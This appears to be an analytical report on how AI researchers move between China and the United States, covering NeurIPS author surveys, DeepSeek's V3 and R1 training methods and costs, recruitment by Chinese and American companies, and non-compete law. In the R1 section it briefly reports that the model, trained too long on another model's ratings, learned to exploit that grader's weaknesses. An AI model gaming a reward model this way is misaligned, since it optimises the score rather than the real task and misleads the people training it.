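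MacroPolo based these estimates on a sample of 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames, and about 60 of those 69 would have been Chinese-born. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points for the share at American institutions. The 78 percent who had stayed were 11 of 14 people. MacroPolo also assigned institutions to countries by headquarters, so it counted a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution, and some of the Chinese researchers who seemed to have left for America may have stayed in Beijing.

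After these counts, people generally believed that China was training researchers for the United States. MIT Technology Review called it a brain drain. MacroPolo judged that talent was the only ingredient of AI in which the United States clearly led, and warned that tighter immigration rules could end that lead. Axios' *Most top AI researchers in the U.S. are foreign* (2019) made the same point about visa restrictions for Chinese students. MacroPolo added that its figures might already be out of date, because much of its sample had moved years earlier.

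### NeurIPS 2019: the American lead

The next count used a better sample, 175 randomly chosen papers from the 2019 conference, and covered all 675 authors, whatever their nationality. Of these authors, 29 percent had taken their first degrees in China, 20 percent in the United States and 17 percent in Europe. But 59 percent worked at American institutions, 11 percent at Chinese ones and 10 percent at European ones.

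Chinese universities were the largest source of leading researchers, and Tsinghua produced more of them than any other university in the world. But 56 percent of the leading researchers from Chinese universities were in the United States, and only 34 percent were in China. Of those who finished graduate school in the United States, 88 percent stayed to work there and 10 percent went back to China.

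MacroPolo then asked what would happen if the United States revoked the visas and immigration status of every researcher from China and all of them went home. The United States would lose 29 percent of its leading researchers, China would more than double its number, and the gap between the two would shrink by two thirds. Based on the 2019 figures, the United States would then have about 42 percent of the world's leading researchers and China about 28 percent.

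Few people expected anything so drastic. The widespread view in 2020 was that the United States had a large lead, that the lead depended on immigrants, and that only American policy could end it.

### NeurIPS 2022: the gap narrows

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that 47 percent of the authors it studied from the 2022 NeurIPS conference had first degrees from China, and about 18 percent had first degrees from the United States. By then, 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China.

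| | NeurIPS 2018 | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with first degrees from China | 25% | 29% | 47% |
| Authors working in the United States | not measured | 59% | 42% |
| Authors working in China | not measured | 11% | 28% |
| China's stay rate | 33% | 34% | at most about 60% |
| Chinese share of oral presentation authors | 9% | 10% | 26% |

MacroPolo did not publish a stay rate for 2022, so the table gives an upper limit of 28 in every 47 Chinese-trained authors. This limit assumes that everyone working in China had taken a first degree there. The 2018 rate is a little too low because it counts people by their employer's headquarters. Even allowing for sampling error, the rate rose sharply after 2019.

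Researchers with Chinese first degrees made up 27 percent of those at American institutions in 2019 and 38 percent in 2022. Multiplying by the American share of all authors puts this group at about 16 percent of the total in both years. The conference accepted almost twice as many papers in 2022, with more authors on each, so the number of Chinese researchers in the United States more than doubled. The number of authors working in China grew nearly sixfold, and this growth did not come from researchers leaving America.

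Most of the drop in the American share came from researchers at American institutions who were from neither China nor the United States. Their share of all authors fell from about 25 percent to about 10 percent, while that of Americans at American institutions fell from about 18 percent to 16. These figures are rough because each is the product of two sample estimates.

MacroPolo found that researchers everywhere were moving less. In 2022, 42 percent worked outside the country of their first degree, down 13 percentage points from 2019. Almost all the Indian researchers in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample worked in India. The pandemic had closed borders for much of that time, and American visa limits and prosecutions had made some Chinese students wary. China also had more good jobs. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based magazine, reported figures from a recruitment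 platform showing that new AI job openings in China nearly tripled in the four years to the end of 2022.

Where researchers went to graduate school seems to have had the most influence on where they later worked. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) reports that 80 percent of those who went to graduate school in the United States stayed there to work, and 90 percent of those who did so in China stayed in China.

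Among researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, the most selective group, the share from China rose from 10 percent in 2019 to 26 percent in 2022, almost level with the American share of 28 percent. But the conference chose only about 0.5 percent of submissions for oral presentation in 2019, compared with 1.8 percent in 2022, when 190 papers with 955 authors qualified. Some of the increase may have come from this wider definition of "elite", since Chinese researchers were better represented among accepted papers as a whole.

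Citing the 2022 count, The New York Times reported that China had overtaken the United States in producing AI talent. Matt Sheehan, who had worked on the 2019 count, read the same data as proof that the United States still attracted and kept researchers, especially from China. Both were right, since the Times was describing where researchers had trained and Sheehan where they worked. *Where China Stands in the Global Race for Talent* (2024), by the Berlin research institute MERICS, concluded that more Chinese students were going home but that the best were not.

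Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up 100 Chinese researchers from the 2019 sample to test the idea that such people were leaving the United States. After six years, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 were at Chinese ones and 3 were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. Despite years of political tension, the share who stayed was close to the long-term rate of about 90 percent for Chinese students who took doctorates in the United States.

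Of the ten who left for China, five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and two founded companies. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023.

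## New Chinese laboratories and home-grown teams, 2023 to 2025

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investors and entrepreneurs in China rushed to build something similar. Kai-Fu Lee, who had set up Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in the 1990s, founded a company called 01.AI in 2023. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek started the same year and became better known. Moonshot's founder had trained in the United States, while DeepSeek's founder recruited mostly from Chinese universities.

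### Two kinds of founder

Yang Zhilin finished his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and went to Carnegie Mellon for a doctorate in computer science, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers with some of the field's most influential researchers. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), he took four years, about two fewer than usual, and graduated in 2019. He had interned at Google and Meta, Apple wanted to hire him, and he could have had a research post at Stanford or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His supervisor recalled that Yang expected to regret it for life if he never tried to start a company.

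The Straits Times reports that he returned to China in 2019, while Sheehan and Zhuang write that he returned in 2023 to found Moonshot AI. Either way, he had not run a model programme at an American company. He brought back research training and contacts, but probably little inside knowledge of how American companies built their largest models.

Moonshot's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after Yang's favourite album. By late 2025 the company had raised more than $1 billion, and many American start-ups were building products on Kimi and other Chinese open-weight models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked alongside the leading American models.

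Yang had studied at Tsinghua under Tang Jie. In 2018, China relaxed its rules on scientists starting companies, according to 凤凰网's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A year later, Tang's laboratory spun off the company that became Zhipu AI, now also known as Z.ai. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Zhipu decided to build a model of the same standard. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who had moved to Tsinghua from Princeton, had also founded an elite computer science class there in 2005, so students could learn from a returnee without leaving Beijing.

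Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and ran a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for DeepSeek's early work. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* quotes him as saying that the people who made DeepSeek-V2, a model released in May 2024, were "all local" and that none had come back from overseas. He accepted that the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China, but added that "maybe we can create such people ourselves".

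Chinese companies had less money and fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. Jefferies, an investment bank, estimated that they spent less than a fifth as much. DeepSeek's researchers therefore put much of their effort into getting more out of each chip.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the design in unusual detail. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them to process each token.

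It can do this because it is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through one large network in each layer. V3 divides that network into many small ones, called experts, and adds a router that scores how well each expert suits the token. The token goes only to the experts with the highest scores, plus one shared expert that handles every token. The arithmetic needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, so a model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed about 18 times as much.

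Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others idle and poorly trained. The usual remedy is to penalize the model for uneven routing, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a bias to each expert's score, a number that the training software can raise or lower. Suppose a router must choose one expert for a token, and expert A scores 0.60 while expert B scores 0.55. If A has been overloaded, the software lowers A's bias a little at every step. Once the bias reaches −0.10, A's total is 0.50 and the token goes to B. The bias affects only which expert is chosen, and the model still uses the original scores when it combines the experts' results.

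V3 also saves memory through compressed attention, which DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention. Attention is the part of a model that looks back at earlier tokens. For each earlier token, an ordinary model stores many pairs of vectors called keys, which help determine how relevant the token is, and values, which hold the information to pass on. In a long conversation these vectors fill up the chips' memory. V3 stores one much shorter vector per token in each layer, plus a small key that records the token's position, and calculates the rest when needed. DeepSeek had introduced this method in V2, which needed 93 percent less memory for keys and values than the company's previous model.

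Other savings came from engineering. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process and move between chips. Its software also scheduled most communication between chips while they were calculating. DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model during the training run.

On a range of tests, V3 scored about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models from mid-2024. It was better at mathematics than at recalling facts in English, where it trailed both.

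### What the published cost leaves out

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in less than two months. Its figures for the cost are as follows.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

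The $2 is an assumed rental price, and DeepSeek used its own cluster, so it did not pay the total to anyone. The company states that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of preparing data. The Allen Institute's $2.75 million figure for Olmo 3 has the same gap.

Many people nonetheless compared the $5.6 million with the total budgets of American laboratories. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites expert estimates that DeepSeek's true computing costs were closer to half a billion dollars. That estimate seems to cover much more than one training run, so both figures could be right.

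DeepSeek's reported cost for V3's final training run is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's design should take about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. V3 was cheap to train because it used few of its parameters at a time, and it followed the same scaling laws as other models. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributes the result to many small improvements, in-house computing expertise and careful hardware purchases, and adds that DeepSeek exploited gaps in American export controls to get advanced chips.

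### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced a model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, but had not published its training method.

DeepSeek began with the pretrained version of V3 and a large set of problems whose answers a computer could check. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, and a program compared it with the correct one. In programming, software ran the model's code on test cases. The model got one reward for a correct answer and another for formatting its response properly. DeepSeek gave it no examples of good reasoning, and the reward did not depend on how it reached the answer.

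For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Suppose four were correct and earned a reward of 1, while the other 12 earned 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each answer's score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so correct answers score about +1.73 and wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones and less likely to produce answers like the wrong ones, while limiting how far it can change in one step. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

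DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimization. The method it replaced, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict how well each answer will turn out. The new method compares answers with one another instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero using only this kind of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps, in which it wrote more than five million answers. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. During training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step in its reasoning.

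R1-Zero was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. To make R1, DeepSeek added several stages:

1. Researchers trained the pretrained model on a few thousand examples of clear, conversational reasoning.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They trained the model on a selection of good answers, including answers to questions that needed no reasoning.
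4. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning in which other models also judged whether the answers were helpful and safe.

The extra stages barely changed R1's competition score, which ended at 79.8 percent, but its score on a test of following instructions rose from 46.6 to 83.3 percent. When R1 was trained too long on another model's ratings, it learned to exploit that model's weaknesses, so DeepSeek kept this last part of the training short. The method works best where a program can check the answer, and is much less useful for writing. DeepSeek had not yet applied it widely to software engineering because testing each attempt took too long.

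DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training at $294,000, on top of V3's cost, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, an article from the journal *Nature*. The article also says that researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected DeepSeek had trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained many answers those models had written.

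Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's answers, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that the method could work without them.

R1 alarmed investors. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, and the company lost about $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. Many people then wanted to know who had built R1.

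### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston looked up everyone named in the five main papers that DeepSeek published between January 2024 and February 2025. They used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers that keeps a profile of each author with the institutions listed on their publications. Of the 223 people, 211 had profiles and 201 had at least one known institution. A computer program then arranged each person's institutions in chronological order to trace their moves. In 2026 Johnston and Zegart updated the study for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, adding the papers on V3.2 and V4 and using a stricter rule for whom to include.

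| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

In both editions, more than half of the authors with known institutions had never been at one outside China. In the 2025 edition, 31 of the 49 people with an American institution on record had spent just one year there, and nine had spent five years or more. The most common universities were Chinese, with Peking University and Tsinghua near the top.

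Zegart and Johnston also disputed the common story that DeepSeek's staff were young and inexperienced. The 31 people who worked on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for contributors to OpenAI's o1 report. But this compares DeepSeek's most consistent contributors with OpenAI's whole team, and the median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249.

The main weakness of the studies is that many Chinese researchers share the same name when written in English, and OpenAlex can merge them into one profile. The 2025 edition shows Liang Wenfeng moving back and forth between China and the United States, which does not fit his known career. It lists Zhenda Xie as having spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Optica, a scientific society. The website College Towns, which checked the team's education by hand, found that Xie studied at the University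 of Science and Technology of China and at Tsinghua, and was an intern at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. The American institutions on the list include a children's hospital and a cancer centre. Zegart and Johnston also name Peiyi Wang among those who stayed in the United States, but the R1 paper lists Wang as a core contributor and does not mark Wang as having left the team.

Errors like these make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. They may also partly explain the finding that authors with American experience had the most citations, because a profile that combines three people will have more papers, citations and countries than any one of them. Other errors hide foreign experience. Someone who took a master's degree abroad but published nothing there will seem never to have left China. The author lists also include people who were not researchers, such as the 30 data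 labellers and 17 business and compliance staff among the 197 people credited in the V3 report. The true share of authors with American experience is probably below 30 percent, but nobody has checked the whole list by hand.

The Economist studied a smaller group, the core contributors to R1, and found that none had a foreign degree. College Towns likewise found that every core contributor whose education it could trace had studied in China from first degree to graduate school. DeepSeek employed some returnees outside this group, including Xingchao Liu, who earned a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, and Zizheng Pan, who earned one at Monash University in Australia. These findings may be consistent with Zegart and Johnston's, since a student can spend a year at a foreign university without earning a degree there.

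Johnston and Zegart write that American institutions "train researchers who leave". They studied only people who had worked on papers for a Chinese company, so their data would not include those who stayed at American companies and universities. The data therefore cannot show how often researchers leave. Sheehan and Zhuang started with Chinese researchers in the United States and found that most had stayed. Johnston and Zegart also found that people who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay, but only 13 people had been there for five years or more, too few to settle the question.

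### What home-grown teams took from American research

By the start of 2025, DeepSeek's team, trained mostly at Chinese universities, had come within months of the best American models. Among its members, Junxiao Song proposed group relative policy optimization, and Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo showed that rewarding correct answers alone could produce long chains of reasoning. Many observers had thought that China's progress depended on persuading its best researchers to come home, but DeepSeek showed that China could build models close to the frontier without many returnees. A returnee could still be valuable as a founder, as at Moonshot AI.

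DeepSeek's researchers built on work by American companies, however. V3 is a transformer, a type of model that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and Google researchers had also done much of the earlier work on mixtures of experts. V3 was trained to predict more than one token at a time, an idea from researchers at Meta. R1 was trained with a simplified version of a reinforcement learning method from OpenAI. DeepSeek also used American chips, and it knew from o1 that training a model to reason at length was worth trying.

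DeepSeek's researchers could learn all of this from publications, products and public announcements. They still needed the tacit knowledge to make the methods work on thousands of chips, and they seem to have acquired much of it by building one model after another. V3 and R1 followed American models that were already on the market, so the papers do not show whether such a team could have made these advances first.

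DeepSeek also published its methods, so American researchers could learn from it in turn. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

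## Who moved, 2024 to 2026

DeepSeek recruited mostly from Chinese universities, but larger Chinese companies also tried to hire people who had built models at OpenAI and Google, and a few well-known researchers accepted. Such researchers also change jobs often within one country, so moves within the United States and within China help show the scale of moves between the two.

### Moves between American companies

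Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer and did much of the early work on mixtures of experts, the design DeepSeek later used for V3. He left Google in 2021, after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. In August 2024, Google paid the start-up a reported $2.7 billion. The payment was formally for a licence to Character.AI's technology, but the deal also brought Shazeer, his co-founder and some of their researchers to Google. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini.

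He left Google after less than two years and joined OpenAI in June 2026 to work on methods of building models (Chang, 2026, *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*). John Jumper announced his departure from Google the same week and went to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had also run Tesla's self-driving software team, joined Anthropic too.

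Meta hired on a larger scale. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then named 11 researchers who were joining, most of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan, in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. They also report a joke at Meta that the two languages new AI staff should know are Hack, the company's own programming language, and Mandarin. At least two of the laboratory's recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks.

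### Moves between Chinese companies

Chinese companies poach from one another just as much. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left the country's large internet companies in the year to November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which drew on the Chinese outlet Tech Planet. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which trains the company's main models. About 30 went to Tencent, where they work on computing infrastructure, data and image models, and a smaller group went to Alibaba.

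Alibaba lost Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Qwen, and Yu Bowen, who ran Qwen's post-training. Lin founded Pragmatik Labs in Shanghai to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. Baidu lost Wu Tian, a vice-president who had been there for almost 20 years, to the machinery maker Sany. It then lost the head of post-training for its Ernie models to a research academy. Tencent gained people but also lost some, including Pang Tianyu, chief research scientist for Hunyuan, who resigned in November 2026 after less than nine months in the job.

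The list includes product managers as well as people who build frontier models, and many of those who left started companies that use existing models. A recruiter quoted in the article says only about a dozen Chinese companies still pay for large pretraining runs, so pretraining specialists have fewer places to go. The recruiter also says DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have kept nearly all of their core staff.

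These moves spread know-how between companies. If someone from Google teaches a team at ByteDance, members of that team who later leave for Tencent can take what they learned with them, even if Tencent has never hired anyone from Google.

### How far contracts can stop a move

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are based, hardly restricts moves between competitors. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, a rule that dates from 1872, voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. This makes non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving, unenforceable there. The main exception lets people who sell a business promise the buyer not to compete with it. Since 2024, state law has also covered clauses signed elsewhere and allowed employees to sue employers who try to enforce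 them. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that the rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because Massachusetts courts enforced non-competes.

An employer in California can still sue over trade secrets, but it has to show that a former employee took or used particular confidential information. General skills gained on the job belong to the employee. Courts in some other states can block a move to a similar job at a rival on the ground that the person will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. A California appeal court rejected this argument in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002).

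Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of documents from Google's self-driving car project before he left it in 2016. Uber bought his new company, and in 2018 it settled Google's lawsuit with shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. Google would have had a much weaker case if he had left with only what he remembered.

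American companies therefore rely mainly on money to keep people. A researcher who is due to receive shares over four years but leaves after two loses the rest. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also allowed it to cancel shares that former employees had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In Britain, however, where many Google DeepMind researchers work, courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete clause. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff there had to wait up to a year, on full pay, before joining a rival.

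China allows non-competes but limits them. Under the Labour Contract Law of 2008, an employer can restrict senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality for up to two years after they leave, and must pay them every month during that time. If the contract does not set an amount, the Supreme People's Court's default is 30 percent of the person's average monthly salary. If the employer fails to pay for three months, the employee can ask a court to end the restriction. Since September 2025, courts have refused to enforce clauses against employees who never had access to the company's secrets.

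An employee who breaks a valid non-compete clause can owe damages and may still have to stop working for the rival. Zhou Chang, who had worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, left in 2024 and joined ByteDance. Chinese media reported that Alibaba had taken him to arbitration over his non-compete.

Non-competes do not seem to have stopped many others. The engineers who left Seed and joined Tencent within the same year cannot have served a two-year ban. ByteDance may not have restricted them, or may have released them early to avoid the payments. Some may have moved despite a ban.

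A researcher who moves from California to China faces fewer legal barriers than one who moves between two Chinese companies. California law voids any non-compete with the old employer, and Chinese non-competes bind only people who have worked in China. The old employer can still sue over trade secrets, but it needs proof, and it may have trouble enforcing an American judgment against someone in China. Once the researcher signs a Chinese contract, the new employer may be able to restrict their next move.

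### The best-known moves to China

The table lists five prominent researchers who left American laboratories for Chinese companies.

| Name | Old post | New post | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | Vice-president, Google DeepMind | Head of basic research, ByteDance Seed | Early 2025 |
| Luo Jianlan | Researcher at Google, then at the University of California, Berkeley | Chief scientist, AgiBot | 2025 |
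| Yao Shunyu | Researcher, OpenAI | Chief AI scientist, Tencent | December 2025 |
| Zhou Hao | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Post-training for Qwen, Alibaba | Early 2026 |
| Tian Yonglong | Researcher, OpenAI, and earlier Google DeepMind | Models that handle images and text, Tencent | July 2026 |

News reports mention two researchers named Yao Shunyu, both of whom studied at Tsinghua and then worked at American laboratories. The one in the table is a computer scientist with a doctorate from Princeton. The other, a physicist with a doctorate from Stanford, left Anthropic for Google in autumn 2025 and did not move to China.

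Tencent confirmed Tian's arrival to the business newspaper Yicai (郑, *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* ["After Yao Shunyu, Another Former OpenAI Researcher Joins Tencent"], 2026). Tian had worked with Yao before. By September he was head of Hunyuan's multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026). ChinaTechNews gives a similar title, head of the multimodal team at Tencent's AGI Research Center, to Feng Jiashi, who came from ByteDance. Tencent may have two such teams, or it may have changed who runs them.

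The five differ greatly in what knowledge they could take with them. Wu Yonghui, the most senior, had spent about 17 years at Google. He was the first author of its 2016 paper on neural machine translation, which described a system that made about 60 percent fewer errors than the one it replaced. He later became a vice-president at Google DeepMind. Someone in that position learns things that companies rarely publish, such as which expensive experiments failed, how the company divides its chips between projects, and how it decides that a model is ready for a full-size run.

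Yao Shunyu had been at OpenAI for only about a year, and much of his best-known work was already public. *ReAct*, a 2022 paper he wrote with colleagues, had a language model alternate between reasoning and acting. When asked a question, the model writes down what it needs to find out, searches for it, reads the result, and writes its next thought based on what it found. Many of today's AI agents work in a similar way. Chinese companies could read the paper without hiring him, but his experience training agents that use a web browser at OpenAI would be harder to get elsewhere.

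Luo Jianlan, who works on teaching robots through reinforcement learning, moved to AgiBot, a Shanghai company that makes humanoid robots. His move is weak evidence about competition in language models.

Lists of scientists returning to China often mix AI researchers with people from other fields. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) covers the first half of 2026 and includes a Nobel laureate and the creator of a plant identification app. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists had left American posts that year, including Chen Ye, a specialist in semiconductor quality control who moved to Zhejiang University. These moves may be evidence about American science as a whole, but it would be a mistake to add them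 to a count of AI researchers.

### How many people have moved

In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that recruiters had counted more than 30 AI researchers who had moved to China within a year. Recruiters know about job seekers and their clients' hires, but they may miss professors, new graduates and people who return to start companies, so the true total is probably higher. There is no public list of names to check.

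Even so, the number is small compared with movement inside each country. In one year, Tencent hired about as many people from a single ByteDance team as the recruiters counted moving to all of China. Meta's first announcement named seven Chinese-born researchers, more people than the table above lists.

The best evidence on how often Chinese researchers leave the United States is still the follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang, which found that 87 of the 100 researchers from 2019 were still there in 2025 and ten had gone to China. More than half of the 41 who worked for American companies were at Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. Six of the 87 were still finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts, so some of them had yet to decide whether to stay.

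With a sample of only 100, the margin of error puts the share who went to China between about 5 and 17 percent. The study also doesn't show whether people were leaving faster by the end, since all ten could have gone in the first three years or in the last three.

Ten departures per hundred over six years is about 1.7 per hundred each year. The conference figures for 2025 imply that about 4,000 NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China were working or studying in the United States. At the old rate, almost 70 of them would move to China each year, about twice the 30 relocations the recruiters counted. The comparison is rough because many conference authors are students, while the recruiters mostly deal with experienced staff. Still, the recruiters' count does not show that Chinese researchers are leaving the United States faster than before.

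Departures could be rising without yet showing in the data. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) notes that many of the researchers in the latest conference data decided to go to America years ago, before the recent visa restrictions and cuts to research funding. A doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA, that about 70 percent of the AI researchers in the student's circle stayed and 30 percent went back to China. This is only one person's impression, but it concerns people just finishing their degrees, whom the follow-up of the 2019 authors mostly missed.

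### What the ratio of 30 to 1 counts

In October 2026, The New York Times reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had "made the opposite journey". Many other outlets repeated the figure, and the article also appeared in The Straits Times as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

The ratio comes from the Carnegie Endowment study of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The first number counts authors who took their first degree in China and were working or studying in the United States, and the second counts those who took it in the United States and were working or studying in China. Both numbers reflect where people were in 2025, regardless of when they had moved.

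The ratio does not count Chinese researchers who return to China. Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu took their first degrees in China, so they would be among the 30 if they published at NeurIPS while in the United States. After moving home they would no longer be counted, because the ratio excludes researchers of Chinese origin working in China. IANS misread the figure as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America.

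Suppose that 300 researchers with Chinese first degrees work in the United States and ten with American first degrees work in China, a ratio of 30 to 1. If 60 of the 300, or a fifth, go home, the ratio falls to 24 to 1, which still looks lopsided. If instead nobody goes home and ten more researchers with American first degrees take jobs in China, it falls to 15 to 1.

The Carnegie Endowment gives the ratio for 2022 as 46 to 1 and concludes that the imbalance has shrunk. That comparison is weak because the 2022 sample was small. Of its 867 authors, about 16 percent, or roughly 140, had first degrees from China and were in the United States. A ratio of 46 to 1 would mean that about three had moved the other way, and one more would have lowered the ratio to about 35 to 1. The 2025 ratio is more reliable because the sample was more than ten times as large and the ratio rests on perhaps 50 or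 60 people.

The finding supports the Times article's main point about foreigners. China has created a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, but few researchers who trained in America have gone to work in China. China's gains come from people who trained in China, whether they stayed or returned from abroad.

### Why people move

Researchers who leave get a higher rank and more control. Yao Shunyu was one of many researchers at OpenAI. At 28, he became chief AI scientist in the office of Tencent's top executives. Since a reorganization in July 2026, he has led a single department that builds all of Tencent's foundation models. In October he sat beside Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, at a meeting with the Communist Party secretary of Guangdong province, according to ChinaTechNews' *Guangdong Bets Big on Industrial AI* (2026). Few people his age could expect a comparable post at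 an American frontier laboratory, where researchers with longer records already hold the top jobs.

Pay explains less of this movement. ChinaTechNews reports that specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance Seed, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI commonly get 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) a year in cash and shares. Recruiters say senior DeepSeek researchers now expect at least 20 million yuan. These packages jumped in late 2025, after one large company offered triple salaries to hire engineers away from start-ups.

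American companies pay at least as much. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, including those who do no research. They offer a few people far more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received such offers. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, aged 24, agreed to join Meta for about $250 million over four years.

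Chinese companies might match such sums for one or two people. Tencent has not published Yao's pay, and in September 2025, three months before it announced his appointment, it dismissed a rumour that he had joined for 100 million yuan. But the best-paid researchers would generally lose money by moving to China. For everyone else, the rise in Chinese pay probably matters because researchers who want to go home for other reasons no longer have to give up most of their salary.

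Visa problems and politics push some people out of the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing student visas since 2018, which left people unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Several researchers told them that customs officers had taken and searched their electronic devices or those of people they knew. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Metz and Tan write that some researchers avoid travelling abroad because officials might not let them back in.

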